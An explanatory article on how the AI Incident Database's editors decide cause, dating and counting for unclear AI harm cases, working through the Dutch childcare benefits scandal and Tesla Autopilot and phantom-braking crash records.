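# Lessons from the AI Incident Database's editors on cases where cause and responsibility are unclear

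## The AI Incident Database and the paper by its editors

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or came close to doing so. Its early entries included an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a market flash crash, and a facial recognition system whose mistake led to the arrest of an innocent person. Editors compile the archive from published sources, mostly news articles, so that people who build, buy or regulate AI systems can find out what has gone wrong before. These sources often leave it unclear what caused the harm or who was responsible. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the kinds of case that give editors the most trouble and suggests ways to record them. All five authors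 work on the database or its classification schemes.

The database opened to the public in November 2020, according to the Responsible AI Collaborative (2022), which now runs it. It began as a project of the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies fund and that companies and civil-society groups govern together. Sean McGregor, who launched the database, is its executive director, and Daniel Atherton is its lead editor. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, provides engineers and other support. The database's *About* page lists only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. The leaderboard credits Atherton with 3,336 contributed reports, compared with 934 for all anonymous contributors combined.

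*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. In mid-November 2026, the highest record number on the AI Incident Database home page was 1828. The highest record number can exceed the number of incidents because editors who find two records of one event retire one number and redirect it to the other. Much of the gap, though, comes from the database's growth, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new record numbers for May to July 2026 alone. Atherton warned against reading such a batch as a measure of harm. Many of that summer's entries came from Kosovo because he had noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press.

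### What the database took from aviation and software security

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, took the idea of a shared archive of failures from commercial aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a searchable database that records the location, weather, aircraft, operator and phase of flight, along with a written narrative. Investigators add their report when they finish a case. McGregor partly credits this practice for the safety of flying, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Aviation also separates an accident, which involves loss of life or substantial damage, from an incident, which only raises the risk of an accident. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it counts as an accident if the crew is burned. The AIID uses "incident" for both.

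The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), a catalogue of publicly disclosed software security flaws that held 141,076 entries in 2020. Its main service is to give each flaw a number, so that everybody can refer to the same flaw and outside groups can attach severity scores or other analysis to it. The AIID likewise gives each incident a number that links all the reports about it, and separate groups add taxonomies, which are sets of categories for a particular kind of analysis.

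McGregor had a political reason for this design as well as a technical one. The Partnership's corporate and non-profit members would have struggled to agree on an official account of any event, so the first version of the database gave incidents no titles and presented the attached reports side by side. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports, and people still disagreed about how much the technology or human error was to blame.

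The aviation model only partly applies to AI incidents. Aviation records draw on flight logs and expert investigations, and every case comes from one well-understood kind of operation. AIID editors cover every setting where people might use AI, and they work from whatever has been published. Every record now also needs a title and a short description, so editors have to decide how to describe a cause that is uncertain.

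### How an article becomes a record

Anyone can submit a link. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the current procedure in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the second version of the editors' handbook, dated 1 October 2026. The procedure depends on the distinction between a *report*, which is a source document such as a news article or court filing, and an *incident record*, which is the database's numbered summary of one event.

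The article first enters the database as a report, with its address, title, author, publication date and full text, which editors must not reword. An editor then searches the existing records for the same event and, if it is there, adds the article to that record. Otherwise, the editor checks whether something specific happened, the source identifies an AI system, the system helped to cause the event, there was harm or credible near harm, and the evidence is adequate. An event that passes gets a number, a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also records the developer (whoever built, trained or supplied the system), the deployer (whoever chose, operated or deliberately used it), the parties harmed and the system, as far as the sources support each entry.

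Later coverage of an incident normally adds to its existing record instead of creating a new one. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, and a local report establishes the incident. When a regulator later investigates, its notice becomes another report on the same incident.

The editors do not decide whether their sources are right. Atherton and McGregor describe the database's contents as "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm", which explains why so many titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly". Editors use one of these words for a claim in a pending lawsuit, but they can state a violation directly when a court or regulator has formally found one.

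### Incidents, near harms and issues

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". Paeth and colleagues quoted this wording in 2024, and the 2026 guide retains it. Under this definition, the editors can record an event before its cause is known, as they did with Incident 1825, one of the newer entries on the database's home page. On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and struck a stone wall during a passenger trial. Nobody was hurt, and the city said the cause was unknown pending an investigation.

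A *near harm* is an event in which harm was about to occur but something outside the system stopped it. Paeth and colleagues' example is Incident 8, in which Uber's autonomous test cars ran red lights. The 2026 guide is stricter and usually excludes events stopped by a built-in safeguard. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not. Classifying Incident 8 under this rule therefore requires knowing what prevented a crash, perhaps an empty crossing or another driver braking.

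An *issue* is an alleged harm by an AI system that "has yet to occur or be ...". A research paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack is an issue, since nobody has yet used the attack on anyone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, calls a similar category a "hazard". Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the standard term and planned to align their own with it, but two years later the database still files such material under "issue".

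### "Implicated" and the but-for test

Atherton and McGregor consider a system implicated if it played an important part in bringing about the alleged harm, even if it was one of several causes and not the main one. To decide, an editor uses a but-for test. The editor imagines the event without anything the system did, produced, failed to do or had permission to do, and asks, "would this specific harm probably have occurred in substantially the same way?" If it would, the system is not implicated and the event stays out of the incident collection.

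The word "probably" in that question means the editor doesn't have to prove anything. The phrase "in substantially the same way" means a system can be implicated even if some harm was coming anyway, provided the system made it much larger or changed its form. Malicious use counts too, so a voice-cloning tool that worked exactly as its maker intended can be implicated in a fraud. An AI company's involvement is not enough by itself. In one of the guide's examples, a company's AI programme exposes employee data through ordinary faulty access controls. The event falls outside the database because AI, though it was the purpose of the programme, had no part in the leak.

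Passing the but-for test does little to establish blame. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that an implicated system may not have been solely responsible, that its developer may have broken no law, and that there may be no proof of a technical defect. For some events, the sources also don't give editors enough information to answer the but-for question.

### The OECD's wider wording

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes the OECD's definition of an incident as covering events in which the development or use of an AI system, or a malfunction in one, "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. These are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition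 does not include a but-for question. Its wording matters beyond the two databases because the European Union's AI Act uses the same causal phrase to define the "serious incidents" that trigger a duty to report.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a water company's planning software recommends closing a pumping station for maintenance on Tuesday. An engineer follows the recommendation, opens the wrong valve and floods a row of houses. The company's old paper schedule had assigned the same engineer to the same job that day. Under the AIID's test, the software is not implicated, because the flood would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Under the OECD's wording, there is a fair argument for recording an AI incident, because the company's use of the software led, through the engineer's mistake, to property damage.

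The AIID's editors count a near harm as an incident, but the OECD uses the word only for actual harm. Uber's cars running red lights would fit better under the OECD's term "hazard".

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger than the AIID. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and a further 5,312 hazards, while the AIID had 1,460 incidents. The method of collection is at least as likely a reason for the difference as the wider causal wording. The OECD uses language models to sort clusters of news stories, whereas people do the sorting at the AIID. The OECD also processes the stories in a rolling four-day window, so articles on one event that appear further apart may end up as separate entries.

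### What the editors studied

The paper first appeared in September 2024, when the archive held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, and was part of the 2025 proceedings of the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence. Paeth and colleagues drew on the experience of running the database and applying its two long-supported taxonomies to identify difficulties in reporting, indexing and analysing AI incidents. They looked through the archive for incidents that strained the editing method, grouped these into qualitative themes, and examined how well each taxonomy could be applied to them.

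One taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts incidents by harm, and annotators had applied it to 214 of them. It separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. The other, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, deals with technical causes and covered 188 incidents. Neither came close to covering the whole archive, and Sidhu and colleagues reported in 2026 that this was still true of every taxonomy in the database.

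The authors were assessing their own practice. Heather Frase had co-written the harm taxonomy's framework, and Nikiforos Pittaras and McGregor had created the one on failures. They report some of what went badly. For instance, repeated work on the harm taxonomy's definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it. They chose their cases for difficulty, so the cases show that a problem exists but not how common it is. They give no count of incidents under each theme, and they do not measure whether any of their remedies makes records more accurate or consistent. Another database could use the paper as a well-informed list of problems, but would have to decide for itself which deserve the most effort.

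The authors call their grouping tentative, and a single incident can fall under several of its four themes:

- *Temporal ambiguity* arises when nobody can say exactly when a harm began or ended, or whether a run of events is one incident or several.
- *Multiplicity* arises when one system harms many people in much the same way, as when a translation service repeats the same gender bias for one user after another.
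- *Aggregate and societal harm* is harm spread so widely, across thousands of people or a whole public debate, that it may not be visible in any one person's case.
- *Epistemic uncertainty* is doubt about a fact that the editor cannot obtain, or that nobody can now recover.

The editors use "multiplicity" for cases involving one system and many similar harms, where they have difficulty deciding how to count the harms. The term could be misread as meaning that several AI systems contribute to a single harm, but the paper has no separate heading for that case.

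Doubt about causes is a form of epistemic uncertainty. Some of it comes from lack of access, as when a developer holds logs that no journalist has seen. But Paeth and colleagues point out that developers and deployers can lack the facts too, because a customer has altered the system, or because the logs recorded too little or were destroyed. A law requiring companies to report would therefore still leave gaps. Causality is even harder to establish because it concerns what would have happened without the AI system, and Paeth and colleagues accept that the answer may be "unattainable".

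## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and harm with many causes

The but-for question is hard to answer when a model, the officials who use it and the law they enforce all contribute to the same harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a computer model that scored their applications. The scandal is Incident 101 in the AI Incident Database, titled "Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm".

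### How small errors became large debts

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated in 2020. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents sometimes have to pay money back. From 2011 the government enforced the rules more and more harshly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on the data protection authority's investigation and a parliamentary inquiry.

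In 2013 the tax authority adopted a *risk classification model*, which scored applications and renewals by how likely they were to be inaccurate. It was partly self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without a programmer's involvement. One indicator was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the Dutch government later described to parliament as a further use of nationality.

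A high score led the authority to suspend payments at once and have an official review the application by hand. The official could not see what had produced the score. What happened to the family then depended on rules that had nothing to do with the model. If a parent had left a signature off the childcare contract or paid their own share late, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefits. The debts easily reached tens of thousands of euros.

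Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even a minor error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a finding of intent or gross negligence, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its anti-fraud work, which gave it a reason to pursue parents whether or not they had done anything wrong. Parents who asked what their mistake had been often got no answer.

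Amnesty describes families who lost their jobs and homes, and marriages that broke up under the strain. The University of Amsterdam (2023) adds that the authorities removed children from their parents. The number of victims is uncertain. Vice's *How a Discriminatory Algorithm Wrongly Accused Thousands of Families of Fraud* (2021) gives 26,000 families, while Amnesty reports that 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021. Neither figure is the number of parents the model selected.

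In December 2020, the parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. By that June, 19,000 parents had received €30,000 each, or more if their losses were greater, and the government had compensated about 70,000 children. Amnesty objected that the fixed payments did nothing specific for people who had suffered discrimination. The data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory, as the government acknowledged to parliament. The government later accepted a fine of €2.75 million, which Dachwitz describes as probably the first of its kind.

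### Which harms depended on the model

The but-for test asks about a "specific harm", so an editor has to take the harms in this case one at a time.

The law and the way officials applied it determined the size of the debts. Any parent with a missing signature faced the same demand, no matter how the authority had found the error. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, a student and mother of three, who in 2012 received a demand to repay her allowance going back to 2008. The model did not yet exist, so it cannot have selected her. The authority refused instalments under a blanket rule, which would have applied without the model.

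The choice of which families to review is a different matter. Suppose the office has enough staff to review 1,000 applications a month, and the model picks them. Without the model, the staff would still review 1,000 applications, but they would choose them by some other method. If they drew them at random from 583,000 households, a family that the model had picked would have about a one in 580 chance of being among them. For that family, the harm would probably not have occurred without the model. Yet the number of families harmed might have been much the same, because other families with missing signatures would have taken their place. (In practice the office would probably have used tips or simple rules, so the odds for a suspicious-looking application would have been higher.)

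Discrimination is the harm that most clearly depended on the model. Officials might have treated foreign applicants worse on their own initiative, but they would not have given every application a score that systematically counted against non-citizens. Whether the model contributed to a family's eviction, divorce or loss of children depends on whether it had selected that family. Nobody knows whether the cabinet would have survived a scandal about harsh rules alone. Even Amnesty, whose report is about the model, calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the affair.

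Incident 101 therefore passes the test because of how the model selected families and discriminated among them, but its title is too broad. The words "Due to" suggest that the algorithm was the whole cause, and the title refers to tax fraud although the accusations concerned benefit fraud. The record's summary also gives dual nationality as the risk factor, but the indicator that Amnesty describes recorded only whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, so someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality would presumably have counted as Dutch. The record lists the victims as "Dutch families", although the model discriminated against applicants without Dutch citizenship. Since a regulator has formally found discrimination, the editors could safely use a narrower title, such as "Dutch Tax Authority's Risk Model Discriminated Against Non-Citizens in Childcare Benefit Checks".

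### Weaknesses of the but-for test

The result of the test depends on how much the editor imagines removing. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and an organisation's workflows. Removing the tax authority's whole fraud-detection process would eliminate nearly all the harm, including debts that the model had no part in, while removing only the model would leave many of the debts. The guide also requires the "AI component" to be causally implicated, which favours removing only the model. That is the better reading, because otherwise every failure in a process that used a model at any point would count as an AI incident.

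The harm taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is more explicit. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) require a direct link between the harm and the AI's behaviour. They exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. They include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 because its model was slow to recognise her. According to the AI Incident Database, annotators record whether there is such a link as "yes", "no" or "maybe", so they do not have to decide doubtful cases.

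Several causes can also pass the but-for test at once. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes voice-recognition software that a testing company used to catch people sitting English exams on behalf of applicants for British visas. The software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before the company invalidated a result, but staff still rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas on that basis. Many of those people would probably have kept their visas if the software had not flagged their recordings, or if staff had not rejected their tests. The but-for test therefore implicates the software, but it gives no way to divide the blame between the software and the staff.

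A strict but-for test can instead rule out both causes when each is enough on its own. If the Dutch model and an anonymous tip had both pointed to the same family in the same week, either one alone would have led to the review, so the test would count neither as a cause. The guide calls the but-for question only "usually sufficient", which leaves room for judgement. An editor could reasonably record such a case and explain the duplicate cause in a note.

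### The comparison with aviation and cybersecurity

Paeth and colleagues do not think unanswerable but-for questions should deter editors. They point out that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity, and they argue for developing methods to investigate AI incidents under uncertainty.

This is a good reason to keep recording doubtful cases. An archive that required proof of cause would have left out the Dutch scandal, and readers would have lost a useful warning about risk scoring in welfare. But the comparison with aviation and the CVE list gives less reason to think that anyone can resolve the doubt. Aviation investigators can often examine the wreckage and test alternative explanations in a simulator. A CVE entry describes a software flaw that other researchers can often reproduce, and it doesn't have to identify who was harmed.

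In the Dutch case, the missing fact is how the institution would have behaved if it had selected people for review differently. The government analysed which people officials reviewed after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019, but even a perfect list of those people would not show whom officials would have reviewed otherwise. Evidence from before 2013, or from an office that chose cases at random, could narrow the plausible answers, but an editor working from news articles will rarely have it.

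Paeth and colleagues also concede that the AIID's core editing method does not explicitly address this kind of uncertainty and leaves it to the taxonomies. One taxonomy labels causes as known or potential, but none covers the whole archive, so many records have no such label. Researchers can use those records to find cases worth studying, but they should not add them up as harms that AI caused.

### When the scandal began and ended

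Incident 101 is dated 1 September 2018. Hoffmann and Frase write that journalists uncovered the scandal that year, so the date probably marks its discovery. By then the model had been in use for about five years.

Atherton and McGregor now give editors an order of preference for dates:

1. the date of the harmful event;
2. the date harm first occurred in an ongoing episode, such as "the earliest documented discriminatory decision";
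3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series;
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation;
5. the first public report of harm;
6. the publication date of the source that established the record.

The scandal was not a single event, so an editor would move to the second option. Leysner's 2012 letter is an early harm in the record's own sources, but the editor has to reject it because it predates the model. The date should be when the model first wrongly singled out a family, in 2013 or soon after. If the editor knows only the year, the best choice is an approximate date in 2013 with an explanatory note. That would move the incident five years earlier in any chart of trends. The editor also has to decide which harms to attribute to the model before choosing a date.

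It is also unclear when the incident ended. The nationality indicator stayed in the model until July 2018, the cabinet fell in 2021, and families were still seeking compensation after that. The European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents asks for an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not formally define the term. It could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and those dates may be far apart for a child who spent years in foster care.

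### One record or one for each family

Paeth and colleagues ask whether the database should record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. A single record shows that the cases are connected and that the authority treated a whole group unequally. But it cannot show that one family lost its home while another repaid a smaller debt, or that the model selected some families and had nothing to do with others.

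Separate records would keep those differences and let an editor apply the but-for test to each family. But there would be tens of thousands of them, far more than all the other incidents in the archive, and most families' cases have no public source an editor could cite. Separate records would also make discrimination harder to see, because one family's file might contain a high score, but only a comparison across many files can show that non-citizens scored higher.

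The 2026 guide allows editors to keep a broad record of a campaign alongside separate records for events with their own useful date, victim or consequence. The same approach would suit the Dutch case. The editors could keep one record for the scandal and add another only if a court ruling or a detailed report established what the model had done to a particular family.

A single record still needs clear limits. Two of the six articles attached to Incident 101 are about a different algorithm, which the consulting firm Accenture originally developed and the city of Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The Rotterdam case also involved a different public body and a different benefit. Under the current guide, it should have its own record, with a link to Incident 101 if the editors think the comparison is useful.

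### A harm to society without an identified victim

In Incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended more content about election fraud to users who already doubted the legitimacy of the 2020 US election than to users who did not. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear whether the people who received these recommendations were directly harmed, but they see a considerable danger to society if polarising political discourse counts as a harm. The Dutch scandal also affected national politics, but the people it directly harmed were easier to identify because thousands had received demands for money.

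In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID takes the broader view and indexes such cases, though they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. The 2026 guide is more restrictive. It classes an aggregate study as an issue if the study reports a pattern without identifying particular events. It also classes a statistical disparity as an issue until someone can identify the incidents behind it.

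An editor assessing Incident 348 today would probably classify it as an issue, because the allegation compares how often two groups of users saw certain videos. This is an inference from the guide, whose rules are defaults and do not automatically reclassify old records. The lack of a named victim would not by itself rule out an incident, since the guide accepts harm to a political process or a social system. There would be a fair case for keeping it as an incident if the sources also traced particular recommendations to particular users during a defined period and documented what followed. The editor would still have to ask whether sceptical users would have found the same videos by searching.

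If such cases are reclassified as issues, readers who search only for incidents will miss them. Incident 348 also doesn't fit the definition of an issue, a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected", because the allegation is that YouTube had already shown people the content. Other tools built on the AIID have a similar gap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the database's reports, rates the severity of incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs. Hoffmann likewise leaves out the effects of AI companions on human relationships, because they rarely appear as individual incidents. The AIID would serve researchers better with a separate label for harms that have allegedly occurred but cannot be traced to single events.

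### Tangible and intangible harm

The CSET taxonomy separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe, from intangible harm, and this distinction is one way to describe both cases. Hoffmann and Frase use the Dutch scandal as an example of both kinds, since families lost money and the model treated immigrants differently.

A tangible harm also requires a specific person or thing that someone could in theory identify, even if the report does not name them, while an intangible harm requires only a description of the affected group. "Users who doubted the 2020 election" would probably be enough, so an annotator could classify Incident 348 without finding an individual victim. The AIID version of the taxonomy does not separate intangible harms that happened from those that could have, because the reports rarely contain enough detail to tell them apart. An annotator can therefore say what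 kind of harm Incident 348 involves without deciding whether it took place.

Annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than tangible harm, and they were most consistent about deaths. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment for viewers, and others would say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. Better definitions reduced such disagreements, but Paeth and colleagues say that some remained, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

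Neither Hoffmann and Frase nor Paeth and colleagues give a rate of agreement, so their accounts don't show how large the improvement was. The AIID has separate pages for individual annotators' versions of the taxonomy, and an outside researcher with those labels could calculate a rate. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after nearly 300 incidents. MIT says its language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, which is reassuring only if the two experts usually agree.

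### How official forms ask about causes

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's reporting framework covers whether the AI system was a direct cause of the harm or a contributing factor, and whether several AI systems interacted. It also has categories for overreliance on the system, deliberate misuse and human error. For the Dutch case, "contributing factor" would be more accurate than the title of Incident 101. The categories for human conduct fit less well. Some officials may have relied too heavily on the scores, but those who reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing signature were following policy, so "human error" would be misleading. A useful form would also record which law or institutional rule made the harm worse.

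The European Commission's template calls for less at the start, only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, recommend a similar sequence for severe incidents, with basic facts first and analysis later. Staged reporting suits cases like the Dutch one, where parliament's inquiry reported more than seven years after the tax authority adopted the model, but it depends on somebody doing the later investigation. Frase and Dixon warn that reports from journalists and other outside observers, the AIID's main material, are unlikely to contain a root cause.

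The AIID cannot require anyone to produce a final report, but its editors can add official findings when they are published. The six sources attached to Incident 101 are all articles and don't include the parliamentary report or the data protection authority's investigation. Adding those two documents would give readers better evidence of what the model did and what officials did without it.

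## Tesla crashes and the counting of repeated failures

Editors who record Tesla crashes often have an official investigation to work from, but it may cover hundreds of crashes at once. Paeth and colleagues use three Tesla records to illustrate multiplicity, or many similar harms from one system. The records, each counted as one incident, cover a single pile-up, a mistake that hurt nobody, and a regulator's investigation of several years of crashes.

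### The pile-up and the Moon

On Thanksgiving Day in 2022, a Tesla Model S changed lanes in a tunnel on San Francisco's Bay Bridge and braked abruptly. Eight vehicles collided, and nine people had minor injuries. According to the reports attached to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 434*, the driver told police that Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, had braked unexpectedly. Entrepreneur's *Tesla Driver Says Full Self-Driving Mode Caused 8-Car Crash* reported that the California Highway Patrol could not confirm that FSD was on and said that Tesla would know. Federal data later showed that driver-assistance software had been engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. That makes the driver's account more plausible but does not establish whether the software or the driver braked.

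In July 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video of the car mistaking the Moon for a yellow traffic light and complained that the car kept trying to slow down. The video is *Incident 145* in the AI Incident Database. The record describes no crash, and the annotator who applied the CSET taxonomy noted only that stopping incorrectly "could cause accidents". Editors today would probably file the video as an issue rather than a near harm, unless a source showed that another driver had to swerve.

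Paeth and colleagues cite these two records, one of a car that braked unexpectedly and one of a car that misread an object, to show that the causes of such events can differ. But unexpected braking is a behavior, and misreading an object is a possible cause of it. The Bay Bridge car might also have misread something. Without its logs, an editor cannot tell whether the two cars failed in the same way.

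Drivers call this behaviour "phantom braking". The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated it for more than four years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 reports, typically of a car losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within three seconds, and identifies no collisions. The investigation covered only the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y, so its findings don't cover the Model S on the Bay Bridge. The AIID has a single record for the surge in phantom-braking complaints, so the surge counts the same in its totals as the pile-up.

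### What the regulator found in 956 crashes

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 711* is based on two newspaper reports about NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

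| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently turned off automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Test version of FSD involved | 75 | 1 |
| Too little data to decide | 131 | 4 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
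| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people and are the "more than a dozen" in the title of Incident 711. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role in at least those 13, and that Tesla's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive.

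The software behaved differently in each of the three groups. In the frontal crashes, Autopilot typically kept driving towards something it could not handle while the driver was not paying attention. On slippery roads, the car lost traction while automatic steering was on. In the third group, the driver moved the wheel enough to switch off the steering, but cruise control kept the car moving as it drifted out of its lane. Incident 711 covers all three groups, but its description mentions only "avoidable crashes involving visible hazards", which fits the frontal crashes best.

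Grouping the crashes suited NHTSA's purpose, because it wanted to know whether Autopilot's design kept drivers engaged. In 109 frontal crashes, it could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver, and in 59 of them this was five seconds or more. That is good evidence of inattention, but it doesn't explain why Autopilot failed to respond to a particular lorry or pedestrian. An editor would need to know that to compare one crash with another.

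NHTSA describes two of the crashes in enough detail for an editor to identify them. In July 2023 a Model Y hit a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, in a fatal crash. In March 2023 another Model Y seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. The 2026 guide would let editors give each crash its own record alongside Incident 711. Most of the other crashes appear only as numbers in the table.

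The grouped record also makes it hard to add up deaths. The AIID has a separate record for a Model X that hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018 while on Autopilot, killing the driver. That crash falls within the period NHTSA studied, so it may be one of the 13, but NHTSA's table does not identify individual crashes. Adding the deaths in both records could therefore count the driver twice.

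The date causes a similar problem. Incident 711 is dated 26 April 2024, so a chart of incidents by month shows more than five years of crashes as one event that month. Under the guide's current order of preference, editors would probably use the date of the first crash, which would move the whole group to 2018.

Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers. NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to check whether the recall had worked. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA cited 20 further crashes and objected that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this figure does not show whether drivers became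 more attentive.

NHTSA has also investigated FSD. PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* describes an investigation that began with 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws. Another investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and concerns collisions in poor visibility, one of them fatal. The OECD's *US Regulators Probe Tesla FSD After Collisions Linked to AI System Failures* (2026) is a single entry for all of the poor-visibility collisions, so the OECD's monitor has the same difficulty as the AIID in counting repeated failures.

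### Small error rates and millions of users

A crash leaves wreckage and a police report, but Paeth and colleagues also discuss failures that may leave no public trace, such as the gender bias in Google Translate that the AIID records as Incident 59. Anyone who translates an affected sentence may get the same biased result, and few will tell a journalist. False answers from chatbots pose the same problem, because a small error rate across millions of users still affects thousands of people.

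Suppose 2 million people ask a chatbot about the dose of a medicine in one month, and one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, for a total of 2,000. If one in 50 of the people who receive these answers follows the advice and falls ill, 40 people are harmed. The other 1,960 answers would not normally be incidents under the 2026 guide, because they hurt nobody. If newspapers report two of the 40 cases, the database gains two records.

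A year later, 6 million people ask the same question in a month, and the developer has halved the error rate. There are now 3,000 wrong answers, and 60 people fall ill. Newspapers have lost interest and report only one case. The number of records in the database has fallen by half, while the number of people harmed has risen by half and the risk per question has halved. The record count doesn't measure either of the last two changes.

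### Variants and related incidents

The AIID proposes to handle repeated failures as *variants*. A variant has the same causes and the same AI system as a known incident, and produces similar harms. The database groups it under the first reported incident instead of listing it separately, and it needs no prior news coverage. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the idea in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, when the archive had slightly more than 400 incidents, over twice as many as a year before. They expected generative AI to make the growth curve "vertical".

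McGregor and colleagues wanted to collect large numbers of inputs that had led to harm, so that developers could test their systems on them. This works well for Google Translate, because a user can submit the original sentence and the biased translation, and others can check the result until Google changes the system.

Car crashes are much harder to match. The Bay Bridge pile-up is not a variant of the Moon incident because its cause is unknown and the harms differ. The crashes in Virginia and North Carolina seem better candidates, since in both a Model Y hit something an attentive driver would have seen. An editor who regards weak driver monitoring as the cause could call them variants. But if the cause is whatever stopped the software from reacting to the lorry or the child, NHTSA's account does not show that it was the same in both crashes. Tesla may also have updated the software between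 them.

In their 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor relax the definition slightly, to "substantially similar" causes and harms. They still normally require all three conditions. If the system is unknown in either event, or the mechanism differs substantially, they usually prefer to keep two records and link them as *related incidents*. The link may be based on a shared company, lawsuit or official response, and does not imply a shared cause.

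That is the right default for most crashes, because readers can find both events without being told they match when nobody has established that. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how often one fault recurs. Editors may also create a full incident where a variant would hide a distinct place, actor or official response, so two careful editors could count the same events differently. Variants are most useful for text, images and other outputs that people can save and compare.

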